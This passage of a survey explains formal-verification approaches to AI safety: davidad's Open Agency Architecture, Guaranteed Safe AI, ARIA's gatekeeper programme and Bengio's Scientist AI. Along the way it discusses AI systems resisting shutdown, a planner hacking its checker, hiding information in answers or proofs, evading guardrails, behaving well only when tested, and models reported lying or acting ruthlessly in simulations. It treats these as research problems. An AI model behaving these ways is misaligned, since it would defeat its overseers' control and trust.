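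Requiring a low value isn't enough, because people sometimes want others to cross their boundaries. Critch describes two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each opens through its own decision process. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to an operation. Without a formal account of consent, an overzealous protector might stop the surgeon. davidad hoped that Critch could supply one but didn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

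Boundaries also don't cover every harm. In *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a collection of davidad's statements on the subject, Lakin shows that boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the body. Clean air and water would need separate desiderata. In one statement, davidad describes an AI "night watchman" that would score the world by its worst-treated citizen, counting both boundary violations and lack of basic resources. It would let everyone have their own AI and stop them from going to war. But davidad adds that if the night watchman ever failed, there would be no way to recover.

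Another problem is defining a boundary for a person who moves. Critch's boundary is a version of a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates one part of a model from the rest. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Demski presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no such set can follow a person. If the variables record what is at each point in a room, no fixed set of points will always surround a person, because where they go depends on what they see. A commenter suggested using variables that move with the person, such as the temperature of their skin. Demski accepted that the argument had assumed too much, but thought such variables might lose the causal structure Critch needs to distinguish perception from action.

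This objection is more serious for a system that has to discover people in raw physics than for OAA, where davidad expects humans to help decide which objects the model contains. He separately criticizes the definition for relying on a single clock for the whole world, which he calls "clearly inadequate". He would prefer to record only which events can influence which others.

Even with a perfect definition, somebody would have to decide moral questions. A reader of the dialogue asked when a fetus gets a boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol a host can serve a guest before violating the guest's. The same reader suggested adopting the boundaries that local law already protects, which would make the system easier to introduce but would also build any flaws in the law into the system.

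### Can a checker cope with a model this large?

The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that people can train policies whose behavior a checker can prove bounds on, and can do so soon enough for a coalition to prefer this approach. Kolly and Segerie found the field's progress encouraging. The best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and of a million by 2022. But checkers for policies, as opposed to networks alone, still worked only in simple environments.

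A commenter on davidad's list thought the method couldn't work even in principle. An existing tool, COOL-MC, queries the policy for its action in each state, builds a table of the results, and checks the table. A model of the world would have far too many states for this. The checker would have to leave some out or merge them into groups, and its conclusions would then depend on how good the groups were.

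He replied that a checker can merge states without losing the guarantee. Suppose it treats every water level between 20 and 21 metres as one group. The chance of the water rising above 21 metres by tomorrow ranges from 10% to 30%, depending on the exact level. The checker records the whole range and assumes the worst. Any bound it proves also holds for the original model, though it may be too loose to be useful. In that case nobody deploys the policy, and the failure is "a flop rather than a foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself beyond human control).

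This objection is more about whether OAA would ever produce anything than about whether it would be safe. On that point, davidad largely agreed with the commenter. He didn't expect existing methods to scale well, and thought AI systems would have to find new kinds of proof, which would depend on a good language for the world model. He called that language "the hard part" and wanted researchers to work on it first.

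Davidad also wants engineers to verify the software around the planner before they train anything dangerous, because hacking the checker might be easier for a powerful planner than satisfying it. He cites HACMS, an American military research project, as evidence that this verification is possible with enough effort.

### A timer instead of a shutdown button

As Byrnes argued, an AI system with a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Changing its score to make it indifferent to shutdown can instead give it a reason to get people to press the off button. A timer shuts the system down at a fixed time, so nobody has to press anything. The *time-bounded optimization thesis* is that designers can train effective agents that work within such a time limit and don't lock in their influence beyond it. davidad expresses more confidence in this thesis than in the other three hypotheses.

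His method is to add a penalty to the score. Suppose a task lasts $N$ steps and the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If the agent hasn't shut down at the end, it loses

$$K \cdot N \cdot (r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

where $K$ is greater than 1. By risking a late shutdown, the agent could gain at most $N(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ on the task. If some policy is certain to shut down on time, the best policy must therefore do so with a probability of at least $1 - 1/K$. Take a robot that folds laundry for ten minutes and can earn up to 1 point a minute. With $K = 100$, the penalty is 1,000 points. A 2% chance of missing the deadline would cost 20 points on average, twice as much as the robot could earn from the whole job.

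The robot also has no use for a day-long plan to take over the world. But if it thought the chance of an early shutdown was over 20%, it might still spend two of its ten minutes making sure that nobody could switch it off. So a timer doesn't make an agent accept correction while it is working.

The protection also weakens as the time limit grows. Kolly and Segerie gave a week as their example of a limit for the top-level policy, but davidad had suggested that the coalition might choose "some number of decades". He has conceded that an agent with enough time and ability to save the world would also have enough to take it over. For the top-level policy, safety would therefore depend mainly on the desiderata and the proof.

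An agent might also build a successor without a time limit, perhaps to offer the successor's future help in exchange for someone's help today. The argument about the penalty applies to the best possible policy, but training may produce a policy with a different goal. davidad said in reply to a similar point that formal verification rules this out. The timer is therefore less of a substitute for the other parts than it first appears.

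He would also limit the planner's ambition by capping the score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. In an uncertain world, more power can almost always raise that probability a little, but once a plan reaches the cap, making it more certain doesn't improve its score.

### Cost, timing and moving parts

According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad agreed that building the world model would be among the most significant scientific projects in history but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter doubted the cost estimate because the project might also require formally verified computers. Delay may be a bigger drawback than the cost, since Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year.

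davidad argued that companies and governments might accept the delay if they believed that even the winner of a race could face a catastrophe. Unlike a race, OAA would also give each of them a say in what the system does. In his most ambitious timetable, AI companies would agree to invest by 2028 and an international consortium would exist by 2029.

Timing is a problem because the AI systems that build the world model have to be so capable. Kolly and Segerie thought that a system able to formalize most of science would be more advanced than one able to publish at a leading AI conference, and that AI could start to improve itself once it reached the level of the second system. On this view, systems that could speed up their own development would arrive before the world model was finished. They concluded that OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI systems do alignment research, might be more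 realistic because those systems wouldn't need to be as capable. davidad relies on international limits on computing power to prevent anyone from deploying an unsafe system first. His plan therefore depends on politics as much as on mathematics, and a "flop" would be much more harmful if a competitor had kept developing AI in the meantime.

Kolly and Segerie also criticized the number of parts that have to work together. Four independent hypotheses with a 75% chance each would all be true only 32% of the time. When a commenter pointed out that some of the mathematics was unfinished, davidad agreed and put the probability that OAA would work in time at about 30%. He described it as a research agenda and said he would love to see a plan with better odds. Another commenter thought he was aiming for too much rigor, and proposed a less precise world model together with tests in many different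 simulated worlds, which might give 80% confidence of success. That would be easier to build but would give up the proof. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses davidad's list of problems to classify other research agendas.

### The Gaia Network

A variant called the Gaia Network gives up most of the formal guarantees so that people can start building at once. Lakin, Leventov and niplav, in *Open Agency Architecture* (2024), describe it as related to davidad's plan but not directly descended from it. Anyone can contribute a model of something they know well, such as one farm, so there is no single world model, and rival models of the same thing compete on how well they predict. Each model belongs to an agent that observes its subject, updates its predictions, and recommends or takes actions. The agents act all the time and keep correcting their models from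 the results, whereas in OAA there is a long gap between writing the model and acting on it. The designers built a prototype for land use and tried it with a conservation group in Colombia. The network uses ordinary probabilities, but the designers would switch to credal sets if the software becomes available. They also acknowledge that rewarding better predictions gives people a reason to turn the network's agents into AGIs, a risk that OAA lacks.

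## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British programme that set out to build it

The Open Agency Architecture is one of several proposals that combine a world model with mathematical proof. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, davidad, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark realised how similar their plans were. In May 2024 they and 13 co-authors described the design they shared in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. By then davidad was running a British government programme to build a version of it. The programme has since dropped much of its original plan, and davidad has given up the political assumption behind it.

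### A guarantee with a number

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if three components together produce a quantitative guarantee about it. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification according to the world model.

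They add that the specification should reflect the level of risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They also say the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if necessary by allowing for more possibilities than really exist.

As in OAA, the world model $m$ can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The specification $\psi$ gives each combination of a policy $\pi$ and a model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_\psi$ calculates or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result is in a range that people have declared permissible:

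$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \in \text{permissible range}$$

For the reservoir, $\psi$ might be the worst-case probability of getting through the winter without a flood, and the permissible range might be 0.995 to 1. The definition doesn't restrict how the policy works inside, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish what it will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing a system is not enough to show that it is safe. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A more capable system might also recognise when it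 is being tested and behave well only then.

Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI take civil engineering as their model for making AI safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a little generous to the proposal, because a planner, unlike a bridge, searches for weaknesses in the engineers' calculations.

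### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the many ways to build each component by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. The table condenses their three scales.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | People judge by intuition | Improvised tests |
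| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models, checked against ones people have written | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Formal rules in which neural networks interpret some of the terms | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
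| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI systems write and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states too |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A combination of levels 5 and 6 |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known degree of coverage after a finite time |
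| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On these scales, the video predictor in ReQueST is a level 1 world model, and OAA aims for at least level 3. Level 5, the top level, has no world model. It requires a claim to be true in every possible world, so a mistake about this one can't make the claim false. This is realistic only for claims that hardly depend on the world, such as that a program sorts every list correctly. Designers can also mix levels, using a very rigorous one for a machine's sensors and a weaker one for the people around it.

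Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough. A few hundred lines of software can check the proof, so people can read those lines instead of the proof.

A proof about a model is still only as good as the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model will then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

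$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1% per day, this comes to 98.6% for a two-week reservoir plan but only 69% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest letting a system run for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But somebody has to justify the figure for $\epsilon$, and a model's past errors may be a poor guide to its errors about an untried plan.

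### What a specification can require

A specification can express some requirements that reward functions typically can't. These include rules about timing, such as "after an alarm, the gate must open within an hour", and counterfactuals, such as "nobody comes to harm who would have been safe if the system had done nothing".

A specification can't include an unbounded score, because a system can satisfy its specification completely, and so stop optimizing, only if the level of satisfaction has a maximum. For example, a system told to produce as many face masks as possible always has a reason to acquire another factory, but a system can fully satisfy a request for 10,000 masks a day with at most 1% faulty.

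The permissible range has the same effect as the cap davidad proposed for the score in OAA. Every reservoir plan with a probability of success above 0.995 is equally acceptable, so the planner gains nothing by raising that probability further.

Many specifications need a definition of harm, and the paper offers one based on causal models. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each context has a default utility, which is what people could normally expect. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome. For example, a farmer's field might have a utility of 0.8 when dry, which is also the default, and 0.3 when flooded. The operators cause harm if they flood the field by opening a gate they could have kept shut, but not if the storm would have flooded it whatever they did.

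Somebody has to choose the default, and the choice can determine the verdict. If the field used to flood every spring, the default could be a wet field or a dry one. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### A worked example: the self-driving car

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, including a self-driving car. The car's specification is a "rulebook" that ranks rules by importance, so the car might cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist. The world model is a set of driving scenarios that describe the car, the road, the weather, and how other people might behave.

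To see how the parts fit together, suppose that one rule requires the car to be able to stop before it reaches anyone who steps into its path. If $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $b$ how sharply they slow the car, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The model allows a delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 to 8 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the worst-case stopping distance is 10 × 0.5 + 100/10 = 15 metres. The verifier must prove that the policy never drives at that speed with less than 15 metres of clear road ahead, in any situation the scenarios include.

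The model can allow for people stepping out at any moment instead of predicting when they will, and the proof then covers whatever they do. But the car would have to crawl past every busy pavement. Designers could avoid this by assuming that people usually stay on the pavement, though the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

On an icy road, the deceleration might be only 2 metres per second squared, and the car would need 30 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct under its assumptions, but it wouldn't apply to this road. Dalrymple and colleagues want the car to have monitors that check whether the model's assumptions hold while it drives. If they don't, a backup controller takes over, with a shorter list of rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The car needs this backup because nobody can safely switch off its controller at full speed. The monitors have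 to detect the ice before the car needs to brake, so the guarantee partly depends on them too.

The other seven examples vary greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program from one language to another with a proof that both versions do the same thing. Another is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The last is a "climate agent" whose specification is to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy. Someone would still have to turn that goal into an actual specification, and the agent is much further from existing methods than the car.

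Dalrymple and colleagues also expected the framework to help with politics. Outsiders can challenge a written assumption more easily than a trained network. Countries that distrust each other could check the same proof, much as inspections helped to make nuclear treaties possible. Once good specifications and verification tools exist, each new AI system should cost less to verify, which gives companies less reason to skip verification.

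### The gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that it thinks is unlikely to succeed without its help. davidad set out the plan for his ARIA programme in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). The plan's central idea is a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that works out the consequences of letting another AI system act and keeps that system within agreed limits.

The gatekeeper would use existing AI models, adapted for three jobs. Some would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with requirements for safety and success. Others would search for proofs and produce certificates that a simple checker could confirm. A third group would be trained further to make them easier to verify, then serve as the policies that carry out the task. If the verifier rejected the main policy, a more cautious backup with stronger guarantees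 would take over.

This project was narrower than OAA, which needed one model of much of the world. A gatekeeper for an electricity grid needs only a model of the grid and whatever affects it. davidad hoped to show that the method worked in at least one such field, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He divided the programme into three technical areas and gave each a sceptical claim to disprove.

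| Technical area | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can turn real-world safety into a formal specification | Software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications, and a checker for proofs |
| Machine learning | Training an AI system to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive | A simulated controller with proven safety limits that performs better than uncertified ones |
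| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because ordinary AI would win | An organisation that uses one in its real operations |

ARIA was more flexible about proof than the framework. In an update to the plan, it accepted verifiers from level 7 upwards, including methods whose estimates are guaranteed to become correct only in the long run. davidad wasn't sure that AI systems could find full proofs for complex machines, so he wanted to develop both approaches.

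### How a certificate works

Among the kinds of certificate the programme considered are *supermartingales*, which prove a limit on the probability that something bad ever happens. Suppose a simple model of the reservoir has four situations. From a normal water level, there is at most a 2% chance that the water becomes high before the winter ends. From a high level, there is at most a 20% chance of a flood. Otherwise the winter ends safely. The certificate gives each situation a number, $B$:

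| Situation | $B$ | Expected $B$ after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe end of winter | 0 | – |
| Normal level | 0.004 | at most 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 |
| High level | 0.2 | at most 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Flood | 1 | – |

The checker confirms that $B$ is never negative, that it equals 1 for a flood, and that it isn't expected to rise from any other situation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,B(s') \mid s\,] \le B(s)$$

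If all this is true, the probability of a flood from a given starting point can't be greater than $B$ at that point. From a normal level it is at most 0.4%, which is within the town's limit of 0.5%.

In such a small example, anyone could multiply the two percentages. But a power grid has an unlimited number of possible states, and nobody can write a suitable $B$ by hand. An AI system can train a neural network to serve as $B$, and people don't have to trust either one, because the checker tests the result. The checker doesn't check whether the world model's figures of 2% and 20% are right.

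### Why governments and companies would agree

davidad hoped that a successful programme would change what governments and AI companies wanted to do. His 2024 thesis includes a simplified game in which each player decides whether to use very capable AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The result depends on how long the players would have to hold back, and on how much profit they could make in the meantime.

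If the wait is long and the profits are small, the players prefer to race even if everyone else would hold back. Game theorists call this a deadlock. With a shorter wait and larger profits, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be better off holding back together but each gains by breaking the agreement to do so. If the terms improve further, it becomes a stag hunt, where holding back is the best choice for anyone who expects the others to do the same.

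By davidad's estimate, people thought the safe approach would take 30 years of research and provide 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, which meant deadlock. He hoped the programme would change these perceptions to 13 years and 6%, enough for a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the others do. The gatekeeper therefore only had to be useful enough to make waiting tolerable, even if it didn't match ordinary AI.

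### A pilot in drug supply

Nine British research teams, two of them led from Oxford, joined the first phase of the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Their task was to find out what potential users needed and draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's software was ready.

One of the pilots, SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), concerns the supply of medicines. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead it. Medicine supply meets most of the criteria that davidad had set for an early demonstration. People understand how deliveries and stocks work, and the difficulty comes mainly from the number of interacting parts. Mistakes can leave patients without drugs, so companies are reluctant to hand decisions to an AI system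 they can't trust. A new planning method can also be compared with existing ones.

For instance, a wholesaler might want an AI system to decide how much of an antibiotic to send to each hospital. The world model would describe delivery times, shelf lives and a range of possible demand. The specification might limit the probability that any hospital runs out, and the score would reward low costs and little waste. A verifier would try to prove that the ordering policy keeps that probability within the limit even when deliveries are late and demand is high.

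According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in the supply of biological and other medicines, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI products. This is useful preparation and roughly what the first phase was for. But ARIA reports no controller with a safety certificate and no comparison with existing planning methods, so the pilot hasn't yet tested the gatekeeper.

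### What ARIA cancelled, and why

ARIA planned to give the largest single award, £18 million, to one non-profit organisation for work in machine learning. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with davidad, describes how it happened. The last four or five leading models had each been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose AI would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million was meant to pay for, and he told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every proposal. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed. The money went to the first technical area, which builds the tools for writing models and checking proofs.

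ARIA next dropped the second phase of the applications area, in which teams would have applied gatekeepers to physical systems such as supply chains and power grids. The first-phase projects could run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. The original aim was to show that giving people access to powerful AI through a gatekeeper was much less risky than through a general chatbot. This aim depended on the assumption that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, which ARIA says the speed of progress had disproved.

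By then Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, had replaced davidad as programme director, and he had become an adviser. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a further reason for the change of direction. Countries had become less likely to agree in time to use AI only through gatekeepers, so the programme would now try to make society more resilient to uncontained AI.

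These are reasonable grounds for spending the money elsewhere, but they leave open whether gatekeepers work. ARIA stopped before anyone had built the simulated controller that was supposed to outperform uncertified ones, so two of the three sceptical claims, about competitiveness and adoption, remain untested for physical systems.

### Tools for fleets of AI agents

The remaining work on tools has become more ambitious. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theoretical part, whose 22 original projects had the joint task of defining formal languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. This work is meant to produce a single definition the length of a dissertation. Engineers already have separate languages for electrical circuits, epidemics and computer programs. The theorists want a common foundation for combining them, because what happens in one system can affect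 another, as when a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity.

In Ammann's design, the software part is a database that many AI agents can use at once. It stores the structure of each program, model and proof, whereas today's proof software stores text for people to read. The database can reject a new statement that comes without a valid proof. Each agent works on its own copy, and the database merges the results and keeps a record of failed attempts.

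People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, and software would look for hidden assumptions and cases they overlooked. A smaller group of social scientists is studying how the people affected by a system could help decide what it must do.

### Eight security projects

The new thesis puts cybersecurity first. AI has made it much easier to find weaknesses in software. Each repair removes only one, but a proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses. In November 2025, davidad suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections that now control power grids, water systems and air traffic.

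ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds secure software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team of attackers. The builders work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers try to break each resulting system. This is a sensible test because attackers aren't bound by the assumptions of the proof. If they get in, either the proof left something out or its assumptions were wrong.

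Until recently, finding proofs took too much work for such projects to be practical. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, or under 350 lines per person per year. Ammann describes a 2026 result in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), a letter to members of a technology society. A team used general-purpose AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into the programming language Lean, with a machine-checked proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

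AI can now find large proofs like this one, so the difficult part is increasingly to write the right model and specification. The property that the zlib team proved is a good example. For a compressor $c$ and a decompressor $d$, it is

$$d(c(x)) = x \quad \text{for every file } x$$

A program that copied every file without making it smaller would also satisfy this formula. The formula doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor didn't produce, which an attacker might send. A security team would need to add requirements for both cases, and the checker can't identify any they have forgotten.

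Software also needs much less of a world model than a supply chain does. The zlib property is true for every file, so it comes close to level 5, where no model is necessary. Most security claims still depend on assumptions about the hardware and what an attacker can do, but engineers designed the hardware and can look up how it should work. If the eight projects succeed, they will be good evidence that AI can make verification affordable. They will be much weaker evidence that people can model patients, drivers or an economy accurately enough, which is the more doubtful part of the original proposal.

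### What davidad no longer believes

davidad explained his own change of mind in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. From 2022 to 2025, all his work had the same premise. Researchers would develop a safe method for using AI, and an international agreement would make everyone with enough computing power follow it or something equivalent. He no longer considers such an agreement feasible.

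His main reason is China's effort to make its own advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, on which the industry depends. Even if the effort fails, it could spoil an agreement as long as China's leaders find success plausible enough that they would rather not slow down. He also thinks that many governments and companies would now prefer a race to a world in which everyone held back, which makes the game a deadlock again in the terms of his 2024 thesis.

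He had given other reasons in a January dialogue, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He said that politicians had lost interest in AI safety since the Bletchley summit, and that anyone could download increasingly capable models. He concluded that the world would have been better off pausing in 2023, but that a pause now would come at an especially dangerous moment. He still thinks the US and China could reach a narrower agreement that lets only approved organisations use the most capable models.

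Timing was another problem. In 2022 he expected OAA to take five to ten years, which some people thought wildly optimistic. The research is roughly on schedule, but he now says OAA would have to be ready already to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

### The engineering he still backs

davidad hasn't changed his mind about whether the method could work technically. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they build the right container. An AI system inside the container produces something useful, such as a program or a small neural network with a single purpose, and proves that it meets the requirements. People take out only the product. He thinks such containers could hold even a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years.

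The harder problem is using the system's answers safely. Suppose people ask it to design a face mask with a certain cost, weight and efficiency. If 1,024 designs meet these requirements, the system's choice among them could carry ten bits of hidden information. davidad would therefore add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible surface, until only one design is best. The system would also have to prove that no other design is as good, so it could withhold the answer but not choose a different one.

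Only the checker should see that proof, since there are many ways to prove the same thing and a proof could hide a message too. A unique answer also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. If the world model wrongly treats a toxic material as harmless, the single best design according to the model might contain it. davidad estimates that tasks with unique answers produce 5% to 12% of GDP, which is a lot but far less than unrestricted AI could offer.

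He also still wants world models that people can read. He thinks critics mistake them for simulators that must predict exactly what will happen. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He still expects people to understand a proof's assumptions but not the proof itself, though he thinks even the assumptions will be barely within reach of the whole scientific community.

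Neural networks can help with such proofs without becoming part of the assumptions. For example, the equations for fluid flow are short but very hard to solve. A network can propose a solution, and the checker can substitute it into the equations and measure the error.

His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, doubted that many small proofs would ever add up to safety for society as a whole. davidad replied that people can verify narrow means of protection. To defend against a pandemic, they could build automated factories and verify that the robots make masks and nothing else, without having to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. This answer is persuasive for masks and software, but many dangers don't have such a simple remedy.

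The theory was due for publication in September 2026, and davidad expected usable tools by the end of 2027. Programmers have begun work on Kolm, a proof database that should be able to exchange results with Lean.

### From containment to a coalition

The tools now have a different purpose. davidad expects both trustworthy and rogue AI systems to exist in large numbers. He hopes the trustworthy ones will use proofs to show each other that their work is sound, and form a coalition strong enough to defend against the rogue ones.

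Unlike the original plan, this one needs many AI systems to be trustworthy. According to The Cognitive Revolution, davidad put the risk of catastrophe above 70% in 2022. In the January dialogue he put it at 5% to 8%, which he still called unacceptable, and in the later interview at under 5%. He believes there are moral truths, that wisdom is the ability to perceive them, and that recent models have become wiser. In January he said current systems were imperfect but close enough to good values that further development would probably bring them closer.

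Part of davidad's case rests on an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it also began to praise Hitler. He infers that good traits occur together, as do bad ones, so training a model to be honest should make it better in other ways too. He adds that companies have a reason to avoid training that makes models deceptive, since people won't buy products they can't trust. The rest of his case comes from long conversations with models, and he admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else.

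Labenz doubted that being untrustworthy stops a product from selling, and noted that Claude models had behaved ruthlessly in business simulations. davidad blamed a training method in which the model is told it is in a test where breaking rules is welcome. davidad had also praised Claude Opus 4.5, but in the January dialogue Vals objected that many users had caught even that model lying or introducing mistakes.

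Labenz also worried that a system doing months of work might have a one in 1,000 chance of betraying its user. davidad answered that if 20 systems work together and each has that chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect. He is right if they fail independently, but extra systems don't help against a flaw that they all share, as with the critics in Drexler's model. davidad thinks that giving each system different standing instructions would probably provide enough variety, and that using models from several companies would help further. Kim and colleagues found evidence that models from different companies share mistakes, which is a reason to doubt this. His original design didn't depend on variety, because it treated every AI system as untrustworthy and relied on the container and the proof.

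## Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants to build an AI system that people could trust because it has no goals of its own, whereas Davidad's container lets people use a system they don't trust. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the proposed system *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world and predict events, and leave decisions to people.

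Bengio and his colleagues think an AI system is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, goals, and enough ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is, in effect, a world model without a planner. It would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could affect the world only by giving probabilities.

### Theories and answers

The design has two parts. The first, which Bengio and colleagues call the world model, generates theories about what causes what, such as "rain on frozen ground runs straight into the river". Each theory $\tau$ gets a weight, its *posterior probability* given the data $D$:

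$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau) \, P(D \mid \tau)$$

The first factor, the *prior*, favours short theories and halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory. The second measures how well the theory predicts the data. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so it has to give the data 1,024 times as much probability for the two to end up with equal weight.

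The second part, the *inference machine*, takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$ and gives the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D) \, P(Y \mid X, \tau)$$

Suppose two theories explain the reservoir's records equally well, but only one predicts that a certain plan will cause a flood. Ordinary training could settle on either theory, whereas averaging over the theories takes both into account. Averaging also helps limit model exploitation, because the plans that Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures" come from overconfident models.

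Nobody can add up every theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the sum. It can train on imaginary cases that the world model generates. The rules of Go, for instance, fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can train on games generated from those rules. Bengio and colleagues expect science to work the same way, so a system would need much less real data to find good theories than to learn all the answers directly.

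### What people say as evidence

Most text records what somebody said, which may be false. A language model trained to continue such text learns what people tend to say. Scientist AI would treat each claim as an event that needs an explanation. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The system would record that the company said so and work out separately whether this is true.

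Suppose 80% of such products are safe. If companies call 99% of safe products and 90% of unsafe ones safe, a company's statement that its product is safe raises the probability that it is safe only from 80% to 81%. If an independent laboratory passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the probability to 97%.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work this out in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a claim, with its source and date. When the system explains why a claim was made, a component called the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible causes. The system is therefore trained to judge truth even in fields where its data contain only claims.

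This partly answers ARC's worry about human simulators, which give the answer a person would believe. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth to be the better explanation because one fact can account for many claims and measurements. That seems plausible when the evidence is varied, but a simulator of a well-informed person might be nearly as compact an explanation. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem is not fully solved. They suggest tests, such as whether the system gives the same answer when someone rephrases or translates the question, but a good human simulator would pass those too.

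### Three uses

The first use is in research, where Scientist AI would suggest experiments likely to settle which of several theories is right. People would carry them out, and the results would be added to the data. The system might suggest that the town drill into the hillside, because this would reveal more about its flood risk than another ten years of gauge readings. Since the most informative experiment could be dangerous or unethical, a second copy of the system would check each suggestion.

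The second use is as a guardrail for an AI agent. If the agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the guardrail estimates the probability of various harms and blocks the patch if the risk is too high. Safety rules can be ambiguous, so the guardrail considers several readings of a rule and blocks an action that would probably violate at least one plausible reading. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could get around it. In the short term, they would adapt an existing language model. Later they would replace it with a system trained from scratch, because a model that imitates people might pick up human drives.

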